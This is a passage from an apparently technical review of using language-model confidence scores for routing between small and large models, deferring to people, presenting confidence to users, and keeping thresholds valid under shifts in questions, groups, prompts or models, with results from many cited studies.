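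On another test, entropy had an equally high AUROC but was not detectably better at identifying errors than a score computed from the question alone. Pishehvar and colleagues generated 96 arithmetic problems and ran the small model on them twice. Entropy, calculated from ten samples, identified the model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867. They then scored each problem by multiplying its number of digits by its number of operations, both of which a simple text search can find. This score had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830.

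GSM8K passed the same check. Pishehvar and colleagues measured difficulty by counting the calculation steps in each reference solution, which a deployed system wouldn't have. This count identified the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.649, and the errors that the large model would fix with an AUROC of 0.522, close to chance. They explain that the problems that only the large model solves tend to be of medium difficulty, because both models solve the easy problems and neither solves the hardest, as in the three-group example.

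### What the score costs

A cascade runs the small model on every question, including those it passes on. A score based on several samples multiplies this cost. Suppose one answer from the small model costs 1 unit, the large model costs *γ* units, the score needs *k* samples and the cascade passes on a share *r* of the questions. Pishehvar and colleagues show that the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only when

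$$k+r\gamma<\gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma>\frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples from the small model per problem and 56% of problems passed on, the cascade breaks even only if the large model costs about 23 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated the ratio at about 12 from parameter counts. Their cascade was more accurate than the large model alone but cost 39% more, at 16.7 units per problem instead of 12, where one unit is the cost of one small-model sample.

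Halving the number of samples from ten to five solved the problem. In a new run, the AUROC for the small model's errors was 0.865, almost the same as with ten samples. Passing 55% of the problems to the large model gave 52.0% accuracy for 11.6 units. Combining entropy with token probabilities and passing on 40% gave 50.8% accuracy for 9.8 units, 18% fewer than the large model used. With three samples, the AUROC for entropy fell to 0.791.

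This accounting also changes the comparison with random routing. A random router doesn't need a confidence score, so it can send a question straight to the large model without running the small one first. The nine-point advantage on GSM8K came from comparing two systems that passed on equal shares of the problems but would not have cost the same. The ten-sample cascade cost more than using the large model on everything, so its fair advantage is the 4.4 points by which it beat that model. At the five-sample cascade's cost of 11.6 units, a random router could send about 96% of the problems to the large model and reach an overall accuracy of about 48%, which is still below the cascade's 52.0%.

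### Calibrating the threshold

The simplest way to improve a cascade is to recalibrate its confidence score before choosing a threshold. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) did this for a photo-search service whose models extract details such as the camera and lens from a user's query. The score was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged across steps. Isotonic regression converted this score into an estimated chance of error and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.12 to 0.03.

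Kotte's models had 4 and 12 billion parameters. Their F1 scores, which measure extraction accuracy, were 0.847 and 0.932. With a target F1 score of 0.91, UCCI had a reported cost 2.08 times that of a small-model call, compared with 3.02 times for the large model alone, which would be a saving of 31%.

However, the cost formula counts only one model per query, although UCCI has to run the small model before it can decide. The reported cost implies that UCCI passed about 53% of the queries to the large model. Counting both models for those queries raises the cost to about 2.61 and cuts the saving to about 13%. For the same cost, a random router could send about 80% of the queries straight to the large model and should reach an F1 of roughly 0.915. On these figures, UCCI did no better than random routing at equal cost.

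Kotte's experiment doesn't support the conclusion that calibration deserves more of a developer's effort than tuning the threshold. Isotonic regression keeps the order of the scores apart from ties, so passing on a given share of queries selects the same ones whether the scores are raw or recalibrated. One competing method used the raw score and cost 2.18, so its small disadvantage must come mainly from where it set the threshold.

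The developer needs a calibrated *p₁* and an estimate of *p₂* to apply the cost rule directly. Kotte assumed that the large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives, and checked this assumption. The large model's F1 was 0.928 on the queries passed to it and 0.932 overall, which is close to the favourable case in Lemma 4.1. Any developer who has run both models on a marked sample can easily do the same check.

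### Training the model to give a better score

A developer who can fine-tune the small model can train it to produce a new confidence score. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Self-REF. The method runs the model on training questions and adds a special "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one. It then fine-tunes the model on these examples, excluding the wrong answers from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them. After training, the confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens.

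They used this score to decide which questions to pass from Llama3-8B to Llama3-70B. The table shows the share of questions they had to pass on to match the accuracy of the 70B model alone.

| Question set | Self-REF | Answer probability after ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence stated as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39% | 90% | 100% |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 49% | 70% | 75% |
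| GSM8K (school maths) | 65% | 70% | 92% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 40% | 80% | 100% |

Fine-tuning gave the small model an advantage, because the 70B model had no training on these tasks. But the middle column also comes from a fine-tuned model, so the extra tokens probably account for much of the difference between the first two columns.

Better calibration did not reliably mean better routing. On the medical questions, the answer probability had a lower ECE than Self-REF (0.059 versus 0.066), but using it would have meant passing twice as many questions to the second model. When Chuang and colleagues trained the small model on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU, Self-REF still beat the other scores, but the share of questions it had to pass to the second model rose from 39% to 70%, which would remove much of the saving.

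Self-REF trains the small model to predict its own errors, so it doesn't account for questions that both models get wrong. The method worked in these tests, but a developer using a different second model would need to test it again.

### Predicting the gain itself

The most direct remedy is to train a model to predict *p₂* − *p₁*. The developer runs both models on questions with known answers and labels each question 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. Jitkrittum and colleagues call this target Diff-01. The predictor uses only information available before the second call, such as the question and the first model's answer.

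Bouchard compared this target with ordinary correctness, giving both predictors the same inputs, a numerical summary of the text of the question and answer. The table shows how many percentage points two-model cascades gained over the best single model for the same budget. The first column shows the results for a simple, untrained score based on the entropy of the token probabilities.

| Benchmark | Token entropy | Trained to predict correctness | Trained to predict the gain |
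|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Predicting the gain worked better than predicting correctness on four of the five benchmarks and about equally well on MMLU, but it beat the untrained entropy score on only three. Learned predictors need training data and can overfit. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a gain predictor with only two small hidden layers did well on its training images but failed on new ones. In Bouchard's experiment, using the gain predictor with up to five models instead of two lowered accuracy on SimpleQA by 4.5 points.

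Marked answers may also be hard to get, especially for an AI agent that takes many steps before anyone can judge the result. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, estimate the gain without them, by comparing the two models' answers. With *y* as the weak model's answer and *Y* and *Y′* as two independent answers from the strong model, their score is

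$$S=\Pr(Y\ne y)-\Pr(Y\ne Y')$$

The first term is the chance that the strong model's answer would differ from the weak model's, and the second is the chance that two answers sampled from the strong model would differ from each other. Suppose the strong model gives one answer 90% of the time and the weak model's answer the other 10%. The first term is then 0.90 and the second is 0.18, so the score is 0.72. If the strong model instead spreads its answers evenly over ten options, including the weak model's answer, both terms are 0.90 and the score is zero. The strong model would probably change the answer in both cases, but there is reason to expect an improvement only in the first.

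Noorani and colleagues sample both models in advance and train two predictors of these terms, so the system can decide without calling the strong model. They also estimated the score directly with many samples on three benchmarks. When they passed up to 40% of the questions to the strong model, choosing them by this score worked better than even choosing them by the weak model's exact chance of being right. This result from real models supports the argument of the three-group example.

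The score equals the true gain if the strong model's answers have the same probabilities as the correct answers. This assumption fails when the strong model confidently repeats a mistake, so the score will favour sending that model questions it gets wrong. In a test where an agent had to call software functions, even the strong model did poorly, and subtracting its disagreement with itself made no clear difference.

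A developer who has marked answers from both models can start with a simple confidence score, then try a gain predictor if a plot of the two accuracies shows that low confidence is a poor guide. If the developer has no marked answers and the second model is much stronger, disagreement is the better starting point, but some marked answers will still be needed to test the finished system.

### Tests a router should pass

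Before building a router, the developer should check whether one could beat the best single model on the given set of questions, as *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) recommends. To fill in the four-way table shown for GSM8K, the developer only needs to run both models on a sample of questions and mark their answers. The share of questions that only the small model gets right is the most accuracy any router can add to the large model.

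That share was 8.8% on GSM8K but only 2.1% on the arithmetic problems, or two questions out of 96. In a trial on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, Pishehvar and colleagues found no such questions, and the large model got 72% of the answers wrong. Routing could still save money there, but neither model answered most of the questions correctly, so looking up the answers would help more.

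If there is enough to gain, the router should then face these comparisons on questions that played no part in its design:

1. **The large model on every question.** The router should cost less at the same accuracy or be more accurate at the same cost, with every sample and every small-model call included.
2. **Random routing at equal cost.** The random router should be free to skip the small model on the questions it sends to the large one.
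3. **A rule based on the question alone.** The developer can route by task type, length or another visible sign of difficulty.
4. **A perfect router.** Its accuracy shows how much room for improvement remains.

Many published routers would fail the first comparison. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested routers that choose among many models. Most of these routers choose before any model has answered. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies side by side for a pool of 20 small models.

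| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.79% |
| The weakest of five routers | 61.33% |
| The best single model | 68.01% |
| The strongest of five routers | 71.94% |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10% |
| A perfect choice for each question | 91.64% |

The weakest router easily beat random choice but was nearly seven points worse than always using one good model. The strongest router still did worse than using one fixed model for each dataset. In a second pool of 13 leading models, the best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several other routers, including a commercial one, never reached that accuracy.

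Choosing a model by task type can be hard to beat. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, assigned each type of task to one model in advance. With this fixed assignment, the models answered 262 of 294 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. A trained router would have to improve on this result to justify the extra work.

The share of questions to pass on also needs testing, because a larger share can lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a cascade of models that check text for hallucinations. Accuracy on three types of hallucination peaked when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of cases, but on another type, every share tested made the results worse. The first model was the strongest of the three in the cascade, so passing on a case often replaced a better judge with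 a worse one.

Finally, the developer should run the models more than once. When Lee repeated the whole test unchanged, 5.37% of the individual marks changed. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) points out that when the best model fails on a question and another succeeds, the difference may be due to the particular answers sampled. The accuracy of a perfect router chosen in hindsight includes all these lucky successes, so a single run overstates what a real router could achieve. Lee counted a model as correct on a question only if it was right both times. That left 29 questions that routing could improve, and the fixed table already improved 21 of them.

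## Passing a question to a person, or showing people the confidence

A system can use a model's confidence to involve people in two ways. In one design, it accepts the confident answers and sends the rest to a person, who takes the place of the second model in a cascade. In the other, a person sees every answer with its confidence and decides how far to rely on it. How well the first design works depends on how accurate people are on the questions they receive. The second also depends on how people react to the stated confidence, which a calibration curve doesn't measure.

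### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Under the deferral rule from the previous section, passing a question to a person makes sense only if the person is sufficiently more likely than the model to get it right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini and over 420 people recruited online. The questions covered specialist knowledge, long texts, facts and spotting deception. The researchers averaged the model's stated confidence over repeated answers, recalibrated it with isotonic regression, and tested the routing on 952 new questions.

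GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router could have reached about 78%.

The confidence score did not identify the questions that people answer better than the model. On a test set of 122 questions chosen for the model's low confidence, the model got 37.7% right and people got only 28.4%, so passing the whole set to people would have lowered accuracy. On the deception questions, which included the one dataset where people did slightly better than the model, the score's AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance level.

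The reviewers were not experts, which matters a great deal for graduate-level science questions. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* studies a more favourable case, in which an organisation's own experts set the standard for a good answer. This 2026 paper uses the experts' evaluations to decide which answers the AI can release and which should go to an expert. A developer with non-expert reviewers should measure those reviewers' accuracy on the low-confidence questions before assuming that review will help.

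### Both designs in one experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised 2026) compared the accuracy of final decisions under the two designs. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned money for correct answers. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and its confidence came from the token probabilities of "true" and "false", recalibrated on statements with known labels.

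In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. The researchers used the results to choose which statements the AI should decide alone, then tested five designs on new participants. The table shows four of those designs and the AI by itself.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
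| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability helped them, but they did no better than the AI alone. Routing, which kept the confident cases for the AI and passed the others to people, did better than either. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases passed to them made no detectable difference.

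The first stage explains why. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement added information. When the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by copying its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided, but this did little harm to their judgements.

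The best design depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer. That policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They did not run the experiment again, and assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024.

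### Why calibrated confidence can mislead

A person who sees a model's confidence usually has their own view too. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that accepting an answer more readily when either the model's or the person's confidence is higher can rule out the best decisions. This is true even if the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence also rises with accuracy.

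Consider an invented set of 900 answers. Before seeing the model's confidence, the person is either doubtful or confident that each answer is right.

| Person's view | Model's confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 0.4 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Doubtful | 0.6 | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Confident | 0.4 | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Confident | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because 240 of the 600 answers at 0.4 are right and 180 of the 300 at 0.6 are right. The person's judgement is informative too, since 40% of the doubtful cases and 60% of the confident ones are right. But when both are confident, the answer is usually wrong. This could happen if the person and the model share a popular misconception about those questions.

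If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad, the best policy is to accept an answer when exactly one of the two is confident. This makes the right decision 80% of the time. A person who trusts the model more as its confidence rises can't follow that policy, because accepting answers when only one is confident means also accepting them when both are, so they can make the right decision at most 73.3% of the time.

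The condition that prevents this is called human alignment. With *b* as the model's confidence and *h* as the person's own, it requires

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid b,h)\le\Pr(\text{right}\mid b',h')\quad\text{whenever } b\le b' \text{ and } h\le h'$$

The chance that the answer is right must not fall when the person's and the model's confidence both stay the same or rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that, under this condition, one of the best possible policies is to rely more on answers with higher confidence. If the condition holds only approximately, the possible loss is proportional to the size of the violation.

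The developer can meet the condition by recalibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would replace 0.4 with 0.2 and 0.6 with 0.8 when the person is doubtful. When the person is confident, it would replace 0.4 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.2. The person can then accept every answer shown with 0.8 and reach 80%. But the system must ask for the person's view first, and the developer needs enough marked answers at every level of human confidence.

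Data from people fit the theory but don't establish how much the repair helps. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgements on four tasks, including dating paintings and recognising cities. Seeing the AI's confidence improved people's AUROC on all four. People with AI help beat the AI alone only on recognising cities, where the alignment condition came closest to holding. Because the tasks also differ in other ways, something other than alignment could explain that result.

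Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment with 703 people, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards each group saw. When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

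Some of that difference may come from the cards. In a cleaner comparison, two groups saw cards biased in the same way, but one group received probabilities recalibrated for each player's own confidence. Recalibration reduced the largest violation of the condition from 0.20 to 0.12, but players made the best final guess only about two percentage points more often. For most developers, that gain would not justify asking every user for a confidence rating.

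### What people infer from an explanation

Many chat systems show no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information this loses. The researchers showed 301 people questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the probability-based confidence the researchers had recorded for each answer.

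| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's estimates based on the explanations did. People's estimates also had a much higher ECE, mainly because, on the exam questions, they overestimated how often the models were right. The questions covered the range of model confidence roughly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Users who usually ask easier questions would overestimate accuracy by less.

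In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the model's answer was worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and whether it came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but the extra text didn't help them recognise errors. The average AUROC was not clearly different between long explanations (0.54) and a statement of certainty alone (0.57).

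The researchers then kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, to simulate a system that always used suitable wording. Both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed. This is good evidence that a few plain words can convey some of a model's confidence, but it doesn't show how people would respond after using such a system for weeks.

Better beliefs about the model may not produce better answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%.

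### Whether final decisions improve

Experiments that measure people's final decisions are less encouraging than those that measure trust. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the argument, or highlighting on uncertain words.

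| Display | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Each step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Individual words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays clearly changed accuracy, but two changed behaviour in ways a developer might not want. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing scores for each step made them check less, and they opened links on an estimated 32% of questions instead of 56%. The uncertainty scores were often too low on wrong answers, so better scores might still help.

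People can also rely on an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants reached only 49.8% accuracy after seeing the answers of an AI described as about 76% accurate. With explanations added, their accuracy was 48.8%. Participants who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt an AI answer that conflicted with their own. This fits *Why not both?* (2023), where people gained most from the model when they were unsure and it was confident.

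Teams of people and AIs can still outperform their AI members. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working with AI partners on a question-answering task got 81.7% right, while people alone got slightly more than a third right. Choosing the correct AI answer whenever the team had one would have scored only about 75%, so the people must have added knowledge or corrected some answers, although only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses.

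Two conflicting AI answers give a person a specific reason to look closer, which a single confidence score doesn't. But showing alternatives isn't enough by itself. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, with explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's main answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Developers should therefore report people's accuracy separately for questions the AI gets right and wrong, because an overall gain may come entirely from people copying correct answers.

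### Expressing doubt instead of withholding answers

Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty", in which a model still gives answers it is uncertain about but states how uncertain it is. Its wording should match its internal uncertainty, which is high if it would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again. "I am sure" would mean that the model would repeat the answer, and "I might be mistaken" would mean that it might not.

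The best argument for this is that withholding uncertain answers also withholds correct ones. In the simulation described earlier, a strict error limit discarded about half of the correct answers. Consider 100 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. A system that withholds them all avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. If the model offers each one as a tentative suggestion, the user still gets the 60 correct answers, with a warning that any given answer may be wrong. A doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a possibility worth testing is useful in the same way.

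Yona and colleagues also argue that this goal is more achievable than detecting every error. A faithful model only has to report its own state, and researchers can check the report by sampling more answers. Training is still difficult because the right amount of doubt changes as the model learns. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to a question it can answer correctly would teach it to express false doubt.

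The main objection is that a faithful model would give no warning of errors it repeats every time. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gives the same answer to each one whenever it is asked, and gets 10 wrong. It would word all 100 answers as certain, and the results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this confident wording would make people believe the 10 wrong answers more. Yona and colleagues accept that such "honest mistakes" would remain and say that only giving the model more knowledge can remove them.

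Withholding answers according to the same internal confidence wouldn't catch those 10 errors either, so the objection doesn't favour silence over hedging. It does expose a gap in the argument, because faithful uncertainty requires only that the model's words match its internal state, while helping users also requires that state to match accuracy, as it did in the example with 60% confidence. When internal confidence and accuracy differ, the developer has to choose which one to show. If answers that the model always repeats are right 90% of the time, "90%" is less faithful to the model's internal state than "certain", but it is more useful to someone deciding whether to act.

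## Checking that the relation holds on new data

A threshold keeps its tested error rate only while the questions, the model and the prompt stay like those in the test. The guarantees in the section on thresholds depend on the same condition. In use, the share of hard questions can grow, or answers with the same confidence can become less accurate. The developer may also switch models or rewrite the prompt. Any of these changes can push the error rate above its target, even if the calibration curve still rises.

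### A harder mix of questions

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of either 0.75 or 0.95, and the system accepts the answers at 0.95. On easy questions, three quarters of the answers get 0.95. Accuracy is 98% for those answers and 90% for the rest. On hard questions, half of the answers get 0.95, and accuracy is 80% for those and 60% for the rest. The table shows what happens when the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 60%.

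| | Tested mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 800 | 400 |
| Hard questions | 200 | 600 |
| Accuracy at 0.75 | 80.0% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy at 0.95 | 95.4% | 89.0% |
| Accepted answers | 700 | 600 |
| Errors among them | 32 | 66 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 4.6% | 11.0% |

The model's accuracy on each kind of question is unchanged, and its accuracy still rises with confidence, but the error rate among accepted answers has more than doubled. This is likely to happen with stated confidence because of the hard-easy effect, in which confidence scores fall too little on hard questions.

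If the developer can tell easy questions from hard ones, the old test data are enough to predict the new error rate. The new mix has half as many easy questions and three times as many hard ones, so the 12 accepted errors on easy questions count as 6 and the 20 on hard questions count as 60, which gives the same 66. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, gives two conditions for this kind of reweighting. Answers to the same kind of question must be as accurate as before, and the old data must cover every kind of question in the new mix.

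Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, created a milder shift with multiple-choice science questions. They set one threshold per model on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, aiming for at most 10% errors among accepted answers, and then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. Over 500 random splits of the data, Qwen3-4B's average error rate was 9.9%, compared with 7.0% when the mix stayed the same. But it exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of the splits, up from 11%, so a developer who set the threshold once would have had a nearly even chance of exceeding the limit.

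Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated the failures for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence ranked its answers poorly, they reduced the failures only from 15% to 11%. Salem and colleagues had sorted the questions by each model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

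### Groups that gain less from a threshold

Even if the mix never changes, a single threshold can help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured this on five collections of texts and images. Withholding the least confident answers raised average accuracy on all five. On the MNLI inference task, answering only the more confident half instead of everything raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a task of judging hair colour from photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

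Shortcuts that work for most cases and fail for a few can cause this. A model that reads chest X-rays may learn to look for the tube that drains fluid from around the lung instead of the fluid itself. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones still waiting for treatment. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the confidence threshold improves the model's accuracy on a group if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

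To fix this, they trained the model to minimise its loss on the worst group, and a higher threshold then helped that group too. This requires group labels during training, and a developer who uses a hosted model usually can't retrain it this way. The later method by Salem and colleagues needs only marked answers from each group, but it lowers coverage. With Qwen3-4B, their full method answered 47.8% of the questions, compared with 84.9% for a single threshold.

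A developer can set a separate threshold only for a group they know about. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.8 to every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Sorting the errors by type of question would reveal this problem, which no plot of accuracy against confidence can show.

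### When the same confidence goes with lower accuracy

Reweighting fails if, at the same confidence, answers to the new questions are less accurate for reasons the old data don't cover. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT to find answers in passages from one dataset. They tested it on equal numbers of questions from that dataset and from one of five others. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right on about 80% of questions from the training dataset and 45% of those from the other datasets.

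To keep accuracy at 80% on this mixture, the system could answer only 48% of the questions. Kamath and colleagues then trained a second classifier to predict BERT's errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. This classifier, whose training data included a different unfamiliar dataset from the one in the test, raised coverage to 56%. A perfect confidence score would have allowed 75%. The second classifier had almost no advantage over BERT's own confidence when all the questions came from one source, familiar or not. BERT's confidence was therefore still useful for ranking answers within a source, and the problem was comparing scores across sources.

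Recalibration may not carry over to new kinds of question. When Zollo and colleagues fitted their isotonic correction on one kind of maths question and used it on another, the corrected scores were worse calibrated on average than the raw token probabilities.

### CALIBER on three new question sets

Training a model to state its confidence may also help only in the subject it was trained on. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used maths problems to train models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and after answering, it estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right. The table shows how well the second estimate worked on maths and on three kinds of question not in the training data. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and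 the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (BigMathDigits) | 7B | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 |
| | 30B | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 7B | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.585 |
| | 30B | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.731 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 7B | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.809 |
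| | 30B | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.857 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 7B | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.669 |
| | 30B | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.673 |

The maths figures slightly overstate performance because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which version of each model to report. On trivia, both models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as on maths, but it matched their accuracy less closely. The larger model also did well on GPQA. The smaller model's AUROC on GPQA was only 0.585, although its ECE of 0.093 looks acceptable. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 38.2%, its average accuracy.

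Finlay and colleagues treat SimpleQA separately as a more extreme shift. The models answer only about 5% of its questions correctly, so the measures depend on relatively few correct answers. When nearly every answer is wrong, ECE is close to the average confidence minus a few points, so the models' average confidence was probably about 35% and 45%, which is far too high. The same training had produced an ECE below 0.03 on maths.

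Another experiment shows why good results on familiar questions are a poor basis for choosing between scores. Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets, so that the estimate before reasoning learned from single answers and the one after answering learned from the success rate. For the 7B model, the swapped version had an ECE of 0.024 on the familiar maths questions, slightly better than CALIBER's 0.028. Its ECE was worse than CALIBER's on trivia (0.128 compared with 0.082) and on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296).

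### One threshold in two countries

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) give an example of how much accuracy above a confidence threshold can depend on where the data come from. They asked small open models to sort reports of political violence and unrest in Cameroon and Nigeria into six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The table shows the share of reports that each model labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9 and its accuracy on those reports.

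| Model | Cameroon: coverage | Cameroon: accuracy | Nigeria: coverage | Nigeria: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 28% | 80.3% | 39% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 69.0% | 84% | 88.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 81.1% | 56% | 94.6% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 45% | 77.7% | 51% | 89.2% |

At the same threshold, every model was more accurate in Nigeria than in Cameroon. Llama's error rate among accepted labels was 11% in Nigeria and 31% in Cameroon. Muki and Owolabi therefore give separate advice for each country. In Nigeria, Llama could label 84% of reports with nearly 90% accuracy. In Cameroon, people would have to check about 47% of cases to keep accuracy above 80%.

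The exact size of the difference is uncertain. With no threshold, Llama's accuracy in this analysis was 20 points higher in Nigeria than in Cameroon, but on the study's main set of 1,000 reports per country the difference was 10 points. All four models were more accurate in Nigeria in both analyses, which is enough to justify checking each country separately.

### A new prompt or model

A threshold set with one prompt can fail with another, even if the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, which gave 7.3% errors among accepted answers. The same threshold gave 7.8% with a more formal prompt but 20.3% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They attribute this to the model spreading its probability more widely when it reasons. The resulting lower confidence would explain why the system accepted fewer answers (67% instead of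 87%), but not why so many more of the accepted answers were wrong. The relation between the score and accuracy must have changed too. A new threshold for the reasoning prompt reduced errors to 6.7%, but the system then accepted only 36% of answers.

Replacing a model requires the same check. During an eight-week trial of the routing system RouteNLP, Guo and colleagues replaced the most expensive model with GPT-4o-mini for one type of query. They report that the routing adjusted without retraining, and that the two cheapest models' share of queries fell from 81% to 74%. This suggests the system kept working, but the routing shares don't show whether the accepted answers were still as accurate.

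### Why reviewed answers are not enough

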